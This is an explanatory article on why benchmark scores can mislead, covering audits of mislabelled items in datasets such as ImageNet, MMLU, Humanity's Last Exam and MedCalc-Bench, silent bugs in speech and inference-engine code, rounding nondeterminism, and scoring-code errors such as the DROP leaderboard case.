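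This rule counts doubtful labels as wrong. Of the 725 IMDB reviews counted as mislabelled, only 173 had a majority for a different label, and the workers reached no majority on the other 552. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, suspected that some workers weren't reading the reviews, because those workers answered implausibly fast and often disagreed with everyone else. When the researchers repeated the check with safeguards against this, the number of mislabelled IMDB reviews fell from 725 to 541. In a sample of 1,000 flagged Amazon reviews, it fell from 732 to 510. That would lower the estimated error rate from 2.9% to 2.2% for IMDB and from 3.9% to 2.7% for Amazon. The number of reviews with a majority for one replacement label rose in both datasets, so the decrease came entirely from reviews on which the workers reached no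 majority.

The crowdworkers saw only items the program had flagged, so they couldn't find errors it had missed. To estimate how many there were, Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine 1,000 unflagged images from ImageNet, a large image dataset. The experts judged 16% of them mislabelled, which raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%. But over half of these images showed both the labelled object and another one. If an image counts as mislabelled only when the experts agreed on one better label, the rate is about 5%.

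Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. The order reversed only on the mislabelled images, where NASNet fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes. The study's design may explain part of the reversal, though. The study used ResNet-50 to flag the images and counted a label as correctable only if the workers agreed with that model's alternative. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

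### Rechecking language-model benchmarks

MMLU, for years a standard measure of language models, is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects with four options per question. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random questions from each subject, and 14 experts checked all 5,700, consulting the original source where they could find it. The resulting dataset is called MMLU-Redux. The experts first decided whether each question's wording and options were clear. If they were, the experts decided whether exactly one option was right and whether it matched the gold label.

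More than 9% of the sampled questions had a fault. The sample took as many questions from small subjects as from large ones, so Gema and colleagues estimated the rate for the whole test separately, at 6.49%. That figure includes unclear questions, so the share of plainly wrong labels is lower. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the sampled questions. About a third of its sampled questions had a wrong gold label, about one in seven was unclear, and a few had several right answers. The experts' agreement on which questions were faulty, measured by kappa, was perfect in Formal Logic but only 0.67 in Virology.

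Removing the faulty questions changed the order of the models within some subjects. In Virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model went from 16th place to a four-way tie for first. However, only 43 Virology questions remained, so each was worth more than 2 points. The earlier ranks also came from a public leaderboard with dozens of models, while the later ranks covered only ten.

GPT-4's score on Human Sexuality fell from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions could explain this drop only if about four in five questions were faulty, so something else probably differed between the two measurements, such as the prompt or how answers were extracted. The MMLU-Redux comparison is good evidence that faulty questions lower scores, but weaker evidence that they change rankings.

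Wrong labels can also hide a model's failures. If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that scores 95% may be perfect, or it may be making mistakes on easy questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised fifteen benchmarks to minimise wrong labels and ambiguous questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. The leading models of the time still made mistakes on them, even on maths problems for primary-school children, and these mistakes were harder to attribute to flaws in the test.

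*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger revision, covering Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several language models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts then made the final decision. They passed 668 items unchanged. Where an item looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose the final version, producing 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain in the dataset, marked as uncertain, with a note on the expertise needed to resolve them.

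Many of the revised HLE items had a fault only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so the share of answers that were wrong is well below three quarters. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on the items whose question or answer changed, and from 33% to 43% on the whole test. Those two gains imply that about a quarter of the questions had a change that could affect the score, as do the results for most of the other models. The models had to answer again because some questions changed, so the gains come from clearer questions as well as better labels.

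Zhai and colleagues give full results for seven models, which stayed in the same order. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, but the Qwen model among the seven gained about as much as the others.

Revising a benchmark can change rankings more substantially. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used patterns in models' answers to find questions for experts to review. In one of their examples, described in Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second after a benchmark was revised. But the flaws they looked for included faulty grading, such as marking "$5.00" wrong when the recorded answer was "$5", so wrong labels may not be the only reason for the change.

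### Finding suspicious labels

Experts can't read every item in every benchmark, so newer audits use language models to decide where people should look. Land and Bikel, who looked for items that stronger models miss more often than weaker ones, started with 20,986 items and set aside those on which their 114 models all agreed or had no clear favourite. For each remaining item, they described the chance that a model's answer matches the gold label as

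chance of a match = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply it rises. A very weak model matches the gold label with probability c and a very strong one with probability d. If the label is right, d should be close to 1. If it is wrong, the strongest models should avoid it, and d should be close to 0.

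Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from items on which better models did better. They then kept these estimates fixed and fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. They flagged the 874 items for which d = 0 gave the better fit. Using the judgements of several strong models, GPT-5.4 classified 81% of these as either mislabelled or lacking a single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

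About 710 of the flagged items (81%) had problems, but so did about 550 of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items (3%). By this standard, the method missed roughly two fifths of the problem items. It also needs many models. With the full set of models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled, compared with 71% when only seven models were used. When there were plenty of models, simply counting how many of the ten strongest disagreed with the gold label worked nearly as well as the full calculation.

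The main weakness of this check is that it uses strong models both to flag suspicious items and to confirm the suspicions. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models barely changed which items were flagged, but the other models may make the same mistakes.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the HH-RLHF dataset for labels that clash with those of similar items. Each item in this dataset, from the AI company Anthropic, has a conversation and two possible replies, and the gold label records which reply a person preferred. For each item, they found the 15 items with the most similar prompts. They measured the probability a language model gave to the recorded preference, first with no example and then with one of these neighbours and its label as an example. They averaged the change over the neighbours and flagged items whose average was unusually low or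 high compared with similar items. An unusually low average means that the neighbours' labels make the item's own label look less plausible, while an unusually high one tends to mean that the label looked very implausible to begin with.

Song and colleagues flagged 450 of the 8,552 test items in this way. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged item with the neighbour that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was wrong. It reported an error for 31.5% of the flagged items and 18.4% of randomly chosen ones.

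These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Song and colleagues had models from two other companies judge the same pairs, and all three judges agreed on only 48% of them. Gemini judged 191 labels wrong, but at least two judges agreed on only 118 wrong labels, and all three on 38. No person relabelled the items, and which reply is better is partly a matter of taste, so 18.4% isn't a reliable estimate of the dataset's error rate. The difference between the flagged and random items is more informative because the same judge examined both groups, but Gemini may share some preferences with the model that flagged the items.

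The third audit, which used physicians, examined MedCalc-Bench, a test of whether models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from clinical notes. To make the gold labels, an older model, GPT-4, had extracted facts from the notes, and scripts had calculated the scores from those facts. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, began by having Gemini 2.5 Pro review each of the 1,047 test labels five times, along with the facts and rules behind it. For 26.6% of the labels, at least four of the five reviews reported a clinically meaningful mistake.

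Five copies of the same model then calculated each score without seeing the gold label. They could also answer that the notes didn't contain enough information. They agreed well enough to produce a new label for 887 items. On 286 of these, or 27.3% of the whole test set, the new label either differed from the original by more than 5% or indicated that no score could be calculated. The two rates are similar, but one model produced both, so a medical rule it misunderstood could have affected both.

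The physicians' check is better evidence. Three physicians calculated the scores for 50 of the most disputed items without seeing either label. They agreed with the new label on 74% of the items and with the original on 20%. If the original was right in 20% of all 286 disputes, about 22% of the test set is mislabelled. The rate could be lower, because the physicians saw the largest disagreements, or higher, because the 160 items without a new label were probably hard. Only one physician scored each item, so the check doesn't show how often two would have disagreed.

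Grading leading models against the original labels lowered their scores by 16 to 23 points. Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model that differed only in which labels they learned from. On the physicians' 50 items, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% late in training, compared with 38.4% for the copy trained on the originals. Those items were chosen because the labels differed most, so the gap on typical items would be smaller.

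### Telling errors from human label variation

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from defensible disagreement by asking annotators to reconsider their own labels. The task was to say how two sentences are related, as in SNLI. The 500 sentence pairs came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

In the first round, four annotators gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, producing 1,933 reasons in all. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each reason made sense for its label. They saw everyone's reasons, including their own, without names. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

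In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction because "the context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". The same annotator later rejected this reason, so the label counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the reason.

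The annotators still accepted 89% of their own reasons. Of the 878 different labels the 500 items had received, 129 (14.7%) were errors by this definition. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per item only from 1.76 to 1.50. Much of the disagreement was therefore human label variation. The definition can misclassify labels, since people can stand by a mistake or abandon a defensible answer. The error rate also can't be applied to other datasets, because these items were chosen for disagreement.

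Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could find the 129 errors. A random choice of 100 labels would contain about 15 of them. Methods that track how a model learns each label during training found 18 to 24 errors in their top 100, while GPT-4, which could read the annotators' reasons, found 46. A simple count of how many of the other annotators' judgements supported each label found 47. Most of the false alarms from GPT-4 and from this count were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer. Changing every label on such a list would therefore remove many valid answers along with the errors.

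### Where wrong labels come from

Some labels are wrong because the instructions or questions are unclear. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, revised a dataset in which annotators had to mark information in financial texts. Annotators had labelled place names inconsistently as locations or geopolitical entities, so Goh and Mueller merged those two categories. They also dropped five other categories that were ambiguous or overlapping. Some MMLU law questions are unclear because they don't specify that US law applies. Careful annotators could reasonably disagree about such questions, and adding more annotators wouldn't help.

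Other errors arise when a program copies questions from their source. Gema and colleagues found that some multi-line questions in MMLU's College Chemistry set had been split in the wrong place, so part of the question became option A and the original option D disappeared. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it.

Land and Bikel read items that their method had flagged and found that the most common source of error was mechanical labelling rules. These rules mark an answer as better because of how it was made or because it passes a formal check, even if a reader would prefer the other answer. The method flagged 32% of one set of chat questions, which pairs short "good" answers with detailed but flawed ones, and under 1% of a set of school maths problems, whose gold labels are numerical answers.

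Many benchmarks also reuse items from older ones, along with their mistakes. Land and Bikel traced some wrong labels to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. A single error in the source can reappear in many variants of a question, so matching results on later benchmarks may look like independent evidence when they come from the same mistake.

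The MedCalc labels show what can go wrong when a model and scripts produce labels together. GPT-4 appears to have mistaken haemoglobin for albumin in one case, which gave a physically impossible value. One script counted part of a coma score twice. Another item required a correction for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

Errors with causes like these have a pattern, unlike the random errors in the simplest formula for label noise. Chong and colleagues tested how much this matters on tweets in which each word has a grammatical label. They replaced up to 20% of the labels, either with random ones or with annotators' labels that differed from the experts'. Models trained on random errors stayed accurate when tested against the experts' labels. With the more systematic human errors, this accuracy fell as errors increased, while the models' score on a test set with the same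 kinds of errors appeared to rise. The human errors were also harder to detect, because they looked more like correct labels to a model. A detection method that does well on artificial errors may therefore do worse on real ones.

### Biases in the designs

The percentages in these studies refer to very different groups of items.

| Study | Share judged faulty | Items or labels judged | Who decided |
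|---|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues | 6.49% | all MMLU questions, estimated from random samples | experts |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 51% | flagged items, averaged over ten datasets | crowdworkers |
| Land and Bikel | 81% | flagged items | language models |
| Song and colleagues | 31.5% | flagged items | a language model |
| Ye and colleagues | 80% | 50 of the most disputed items | physicians |
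| Weber-Genzel and colleagues | 14.7% | labels on items chosen for disagreement | the original annotators |

Only the MMLU figure estimates how common faults are in a whole benchmark. A high percentage among flagged items mainly shows that the flagging works. To estimate the overall rate, researchers also have to check some unflagged items. In Land and Bikel's audit, 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the unflagged ones were faulty, which gives an overall rate of under 7%.

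Checking only the items on which a model's answer was marked wrong introduces another bias. This check can find correct answers that were marked wrong because of faulty labels, but it misses wrong answers that were marked correct for the same reason. Correcting the labels can then raise the model's score but not lower it.

The invented model B from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. It scored 89.5% on 1,000 items, partly because it had learned to reproduce 40 wrong labels. Checking only its 105 failures would reveal 10 right answers marked wrong and raise the score to 90.5%, although its true accuracy is only 86.5%. For model A, which matched only two wrong labels, the same procedure gives 92.2%, close to the true 92.0%. The bias is therefore worst for models that have learned the benchmark's mistakes. Developers who correct only their own model's failures also gain an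 unfair advantage over competitors whose answers haven't been rechecked. The remedy is to check at least a random sample of successes as well, and to score every model against the same corrected labels.

Audits that rely on models' disagreement with the gold labels have a similar weakness. They miss label errors when the models make the same mistake as the annotators. They also flag correct labels when the models share a mistake that the annotators avoided, and if a model is then used to help decide which label is right, it may repeat the mistake. The corrected benchmark would then favour models that resemble those used in the audit.

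Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, measured how often three models shared mistakes on a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it wasn't the gold label. This agreement is weaker evidence against those labels than it would be if the models made mistakes independently. When two models were both wrong according to the gold labels, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% when the researchers shuffled the answers across questions. Some of these shared mistakes may really be wrong labels, but Kim and colleagues found that models also tend to share mistakes on text questions. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore call the 134 questions candidates for human review.

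Several of the audits include safeguards against this. Ye and colleagues hid the gold label, which stopped it from influencing the new one. Song and colleagues used judges from different companies. This shows which verdicts depend on the choice of judge, but it can't expose a mistake that all the judges share. Human experts are a more independent check, especially if they also examine unflagged items. HLE-Verified has a category for uncertain items, so nobody has to choose a single answer when the evidence doesn't support one.

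The audit software needs checking too. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program filled in some of the models' answers with the gold labels, so the models appeared to agree with the benchmark when they didn't. After the team fixed this bug, the models unanimously rejected the gold label on eleven times as many questions.

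## Bugs in model and experiment code

Researchers measure how label errors affect a score by changing only the labels. They can measure the effect of a bug the same way, by running an experiment with correct code, then adding a known bug and running it again. Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2024) did this with speech recognition and speech translation software in *When Good and Reproducible Results are a Giant with Feet of Clay*.

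### Three padding bugs

They studied six open-source packages that implement the Conformer, a neural network design that many speech systems use. They looked for bugs by varying the inference batch size, the number of recordings a trained model processes at once. Larger batches make better use of the hardware, but the batch size shouldn't affect the model's answers.

Recordings in a batch usually differ in length, but the hardware needs them to be equally long, so the software fills the shorter ones with meaningless values, known as padding. A 3-second recording in a batch with a 10-second one gets 7 seconds of padding. Correct code ignores the padding, so the short recording gets the same transcript as it would alone. In all six packages, however, the output depended on the batch size, and Papi and colleagues traced this to three bugs.

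The convolution bug is in layers that calculate each value from a small window of neighbouring values. At the end of a recording, some windows include both sound and padding, so the layers write nonzero values into the padding. The code fails to reset these values to zero, and they distort later calculations. The subsampling bug is a similar oversight in two earlier layers, which shorten the recording to a quarter of its length. It distorts the last real values in the recording.

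The position bug affects the numbers that represent how far apart two moments are. The code stores these numbers in a grid and aligns them with a shift that moves values from the end of one row to the start of the next. When part of the grid is padding, the shift moves values from the padding into the part that represents real sound.

Four of the packages had all three bugs. NeMo had only the subsampling and position bugs. TorchAudio had only the convolution bug, because it lacks the components where the other two occur.

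Papi and colleagues then wrote a correct version and added the bugs to it, one at a time and all together. The table gives the word error rate on English speech, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript.

| Code | Batch size 1 | Batch size 10 | Batch size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10.52 | 10.52 | 10.52 |
| Correct, with faster arithmetic | 10.73 | 10.73 | 10.73 |
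| Convolution bug | 10.72 | 11.25 | 19.50 |
| Subsampling bug | 10.73 | 10.74 | 10.74 |
| Position bug | 10.46 | 10.62 | 10.73 |
| All three bugs | 11.32 | 14.25 | 54.56 |

The versions with bugs all used faster but less precise arithmetic, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. With all three bugs and a batch size of 100, the errors amounted to more than half the words, which anyone would notice. The scores at the smaller batch sizes don't look suspicious, because error rates of 11.32% and 14.25% are still better than the 15.6% an older design achieved on the same test. With the position bug alone, the error rate at a batch size of 1 was slightly lower than with correct code.

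Translation scores didn't reveal the bugs either. From English to German, the model with all three bugs scored 24.68 BLEU at a batch size of 1, compared with 24.67 for the correct model and 24.2 for the best earlier system that Papi and colleagues list. Anyone who runs the same code with the same batch size will get the same score, so a good, reproducible score doesn't show that the code is right.

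A batch of one recording contains no padding, so the bugs can't affect a trained model at that batch size. The differences in the first column must come from training, when batches did contain padding, or from chance variation between training runs. The differences along each row are firmer evidence, because only the batch size changes.

### How the bugs made a method look useful

Papi and colleagues then asked what would happen if someone tested a new idea on the buggy code. They chose CTC compression, which shortens the model's internal sequence of values for a recording by merging neighbours that seem to represent the same sound. CTC compression saves time and memory, and earlier work on another architecture had found that it barely changed translation quality. They suspected it would hide the bugs, because shorter sequences need less padding.

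| Code | Compression | Batch size 1 | Batch size 10 | Batch size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | 10.52 | 10.52 | 10.52 |
| Correct | yes | 10.64 | 10.64 | 10.64 |
| All three bugs | no | 11.32 | 14.25 | 54.56 |
| All three bugs | yes | 10.39 | 10.34 | 10.81 |

With the correct code, compression raised the error rate slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. With the buggy code, compression lowered the error rate significantly at every batch size. A team using the buggy code would have concluded that compression makes speech recognition more accurate.

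Running two models on the same code keeps a comparison fair only if the bugs affect both models equally. These bugs did much less harm to the model with compression, so the comparison would have been unfair, though the shared code would have made it look fair. The lowest error rate in the table, 10.34%, also comes from buggy code, so choosing the version with the best score would have meant choosing one with bugs.

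The 0.93-point gain at a batch size of 1 could be partly luck, because it is fairly small and the significance test that Papi and colleagues used accounts for the choice of test sentences but not for chance differences between training runs. Luck can't plausibly explain the gains of 3.9 and 43.8 points at the larger batch sizes.

Translation into eight languages gave a similar result. With correct code, compression raised the average BLEU score by 0.29 points, with a significant gain in two languages and a significant loss in one. With buggy code, it raised the average by 0.5 points at a batch size of 1 and by 4.1 points at a batch size of 100, where the gain was significant in all eight languages.

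The experiment covers one architecture and two speech tasks. Papi and colleagues planted the bugs in their own code, so they didn't measure how far off any published result from the six packages might be. Padding can cause trouble in language models too. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) reports that when the software fails to hide padding from the model, even small amounts alter the model's internal values and lower the quality of its output in smaller and older models.

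### Invariance tests and unit tests

Varying the batch size is an invariance test, in which a researcher changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. Such a test needs no gold labels and can reveal a bug even when the model scores well. Programmers can build it into a unit test, a small automatic check that one piece of code works correctly.

Papi and colleagues released pangoliNN, a package of ready-made unit tests for neural networks. Some of the tests check that padding and batching don't alter a network's output. Others check causality, meaning that later parts of the input don't affect earlier parts of the output. If they do, a model that is supposed to predict what comes next may score well because it already has access to the answer. None of these tests requires a trained model, so they take very little compute to run.

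Researchers need to compare the outputs themselves. Someone who looked only at scores would probably have missed the subsampling bug, which moved the error rate only from 10.73% to 10.74%. They also need to turn off the faster arithmetic, because it causes small differences even in correct code.

The team also proposed five questions for conference checklists. They ask whether:

- the authors have tested their code
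- unit tests cover their assumptions about how it behaves
- those tests ran on the version used in the experiments and on any released version
- the tests run automatically after every change
- a second person has reviewed each change

Papi and colleagues examined eight sets of review forms from major conferences and a journal. Five included a score for reproducibility. Three mentioned correctness, but none explicitly referred to the correctness of the code.

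Unit tests can only check properties that someone has thought of. A network could handle padding correctly and still contain the wrong formula. No test in pangoliNN would catch the full-stop bug in the product review example, because that bug isn't in the network.

### What repeat runs uncovered

Planting a bug shows how much damage it can do but not how often published experiments contain one. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) provides some evidence of how often they do. It draws on ReproHum, a project in which 20 partner laboratories repeat published experiments where people judge the output of NLP systems. The project systematically selected six experiments from papers published between 2018 and 2022, and Thomson and colleagues found at least one flaw in each.

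Two of the six experiments had coding errors. The others had problems such as participants' answers excluded without justification, a confusing form for entering ratings, and numbers in the paper that didn't match the data. One experiment had also published identifying codes for its paid annotators, an ethical lapse that doesn't affect the results.

One of the coding errors was in a program that counted factual mistakes annotators had marked in generated texts. The program stored the mistakes in a Python dictionary, a lookup table that holds one value for each key. The key consisted of the text and the sentence number, so if a sentence contained two mistakes, the second overwrote the first. Thomson and colleagues illustrate this with invented basketball reports containing four mistakes, two in numbers and two in names. One sentence has a mistake of each kind, so the program misses one of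 the wrong numbers and counts only three mistakes. Adding the word's position to the key fixes the bug.

This bug makes a system whose mistakes cluster in a few sentences look more accurate than one that makes the same number of mistakes in separate sentences. It causes no error message, and the resulting totals look reasonable.

Another error was in a script that prepared texts from several systems for annotators to compare. Because of a wrong file name, it showed the second system's texts twice and left out the third system's. The original researchers said they introduced the mistake after running their experiment, while documenting their code. If so, the published result is unaffected, but anyone who repeated the experiment with the released script would have compared the wrong systems. An automatic check that the texts differ would have caught the mistake.

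Six experiments are too few to estimate how common flaws are. If only 60% of all experiments were flawed, a random sample of six would all be flawed about one time in twenty. The estimate for coding errors is even less precise: two cases in six give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 78%.

The project also depended on authors' cooperation, and only 13% of those it contacted were willing and able to supply the information needed to repeat their experiments. Thomson and colleagues see no reason to think that the other experiments have fewer flaws. That seems right, since authors with well-organised files are probably the most likely to help. Thomson and colleagues also cite an audit of trials submitted to a medical journal, which found flaws in 44% of the trials with individual patient data available and in 2% of those without. The lower rate isn't reassuring, because flaws are harder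 to find without the data.

Peer review is unlikely to find bugs like these. In a blog post, *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, Reiter points out that reviewers usually can't see the code, and that even with access they would need far more time than they now take. Repeating the experiment is more thorough, but a second team that runs the original code unchanged will reproduce the bug along with the result. Thomson and colleagues found flaws partly by trying to recalculate published figures from the raw data and investigating when the numbers differed.

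### Crashing and silent bugs

Many bugs do no harm to an evaluation because they stop the program. *An Empirical Study on the Bugs Found while Reusing Pre-trained Natural Language Processing Models* (Pan, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) classified 984 bugs that developers had reported while reusing 11 popular NLP models. Of these, 68.3% crashed the program, while 16.0% made it behave incorrectly and 8.1% made the model perform badly.

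Silent bugs, which produce wrong results without an error message, are the main threat to internal validity from code, although they are a minority of bug reports. Researchers have to fix a crash before they have a score to publish, but they can publish a wrong score from a silent bug without noticing.

They may also be more common than the reports suggest, because people can only report bugs they have noticed. Suppose developers report 90% of crashes but only 20% of the bugs that give wrong behaviour. For every 100 bugs reported, the 68.3% and 16.0% would then correspond to about 76 crashing bugs and 80 that give wrong behaviour. These rates are hypothetical, but they show that the percentages are a poor guide to bugs that nobody has found.

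A later study, *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in inference engines, the software that runs trained language models efficiently. Of the 929 bugs it examined in five engines, about 65% caused a crash, 13% caused unexpected output, and 1% were internal faults that the engine didn't detect. When the generated text itself was wrong, the most common sign was garbled characters, followed by meaningless text. Both are easy to spot, but users have much less reason to suspect a bug that makes a model choose the wrong option in a multiple-choice test a little more often.

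### Bugs in the software that runs language models

In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for silent errors in two popular inference engines, vLLM and SGLang. They found 90 in the engines' public bug reports and studied the 70 that developers had resolved. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was output that looked normal but scored worse on benchmarks. The causes ranged from the definition of a particular model to the low-level code that does its arithmetic.

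One of these bugs lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Some layers of Gemma 3 should attend only to nearby text, but vLLM applied this restriction to every layer. The model still wrote fluent answers. When asked for the cost of a food order, it correctly worked out prices of $15, $3 and $2, but then added 15 + 15 + 15. A reader would naturally blame the model's arithmetic, and the developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations.

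Results can differ greatly between engines even when every engine works as its developers intended. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines and a standard reference implementation, keeping the model weights, prompts and hardware the same. One model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, solved 78.5% of the GSM8K maths problems on the reference implementation and 61.9% on the Ollama engine.

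Pape and colleagues found two main causes. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to prompts that were already complete, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. By default, Ollama also penalised words that had already appeared in the answer, which is a poor fit for worked solutions that need to repeat numbers. Turning off this penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama's developers may have chosen the penalty deliberately, but it counts as a bug in a study that doesn't report it, because the code doesn't do what the researchers reported.

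The choice of engine seldom changed how the models ranked. Their order matched the reference implementation in 19 of 20 comparisons, mostly because their scores were far apart. The one reversal was on a 198-question science test, where Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model by five questions on the reference implementation but lost to it by one on the LMDeploy engine. Readers often can't check which engine a study used, though. Among 2,257 papers that ran language models locally and released no code, only 36% named the engine.

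A neglected setting can have an even larger effect. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the maximum length of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K problems. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens (words or pieces of words), 51.55% with 256 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. The first score is clearly suspect, but the second could pass for the result of a mediocre model, although the limit had cut off 59% of the answers. Reporting the share of answers that reach the limit would expose the problem.

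Outsiders are less likely to find a bug when a model runs on its developer's servers. In August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem looked like normal variation at first. The Decoder reported that some requests went to the wrong servers, and that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the bugs. A researcher who tested Claude in those weeks could have recorded too low a score without making a mistake.

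### Telling a bug from rounding

The batch-size test is harder to apply to large language models, because their output can change with the batch size even when the code is correct. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software groups these additions. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model, so the same prompt can get different answers at different times.

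A tiny difference can change a model's answer when two words are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model always picked the likelier word, so the two answers diverged from there.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of batch size, number of graphics cards and card type. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on a competition maths test. That test has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers make a large difference. On a 500-question test, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With the more precise 32-bit format, it fell to 0 on the small test and 0.12 points on the large one.

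A researcher who wants to use the batch-size test on a language model should therefore run it in 32-bit arithmetic. Alternatively, some engines, such as SGLang, have a deterministic mode that groups the additions in the same way whatever the batch size. If the output still changes substantially with either method, a bug becomes much more likely.

Gu and colleagues separate bugs from rounding in another way, by comparing a suspect engine with a trusted reference implementation. Their system, EKKA, runs the reference twice, once in the usual low precision and once in high precision, and calculates for each component of the model:

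error ratio = (difference between suspect engine and high-precision reference) / (difference between low-precision and high-precision reference)

The denominator measures the effect of rounding alone, so a correct component should have a ratio of about 1. In the paper's tests, at least 99% of correct components had a ratio below about 1.4, while faulty components had ratios from 3.1 to over 1,000. EKKA looks for the earliest component at which the ratio rises and stays high, since any error there will carry over into later components.

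EKKA included the faulty component among its top three candidates in 80% of single attempts on 17 known bugs. Gu and colleagues selected bugs they could reproduce, so the rate may be lower for bugs that appear only under heavy load or on unusual hardware. EKKA also identified four unresolved bugs, and the engines' developers confirmed all of them.

This method works only if the reference is correct. In the Conformer study, every package that contained the relevant components had the subsampling and position bugs, so comparing two of those packages could have missed both bugs. The batch-size test exposed the bugs because it compares a program with itself and doesn't need a correct reference.

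## Errors in scoring code and test-based graders

A model can run on bug-free software and still get the wrong score if the scoring program extracts its answer incorrectly or compares it wrongly with the gold label. Researchers can isolate the effect of this scoring code by saving the model's answers once and scoring them in several ways.

Verma scored the same Qwen3-8B answers to 1,319 GSM8K maths problems under different extraction rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for set phrases and equals signs, gave 54.59%, perhaps because worked solutions contain equals signs long before the final answer. Since the answers didn't change, the rules account for the whole spread of 35.8 points. The highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate, because a rule can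 pick up the right number by accident. Finding the best rule requires someone to read the answers on which the rules disagree.

### The DROP case

In 2023, the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, added DROP, a benchmark in which a model reads a paragraph and has to count, sort or calculate something from it. Most models scored below 10 out of 100. *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post by Hugging Face, the company that ran the ranking, explains what went wrong.

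Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so Hugging Face compared each model's DROP score with its average on four other benchmarks. Only a few models showed the expected relationship. The rest, including strong models such as Falcon 180B, had very low DROP scores.

DROP gives partial credit using F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the gold answer with the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the model's. Before comparing the two answers, the scoring code normalises them by splitting them into chunks at spaces and hyphens, removing punctuation, and converting any chunk that is a number to a standard form, so "10" becomes "10.0".

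In one case the gold answer was "10", which the code converted to "10.0". The model wrote "10" followed by two line breaks and the word "Passage:". The code didn't split text at line breaks, so it treated the model's output as a single chunk that wasn't a number and didn't convert it. A later step replaced the line breaks with a space, which left a plain "10" to compare with "10.0". The two didn't match, so the correct answer scored zero.

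The model wrote "Passage:" because the prompt contained worked examples, and good models tended to continue the pattern by inventing another. The harness ended generation only at a full stop, which often came well into the invented passage. The extra words lowered F1 further. Here the scorer compared seven different words with a one-word gold answer, so F1 would have been only 25% even if the numbers had matched.

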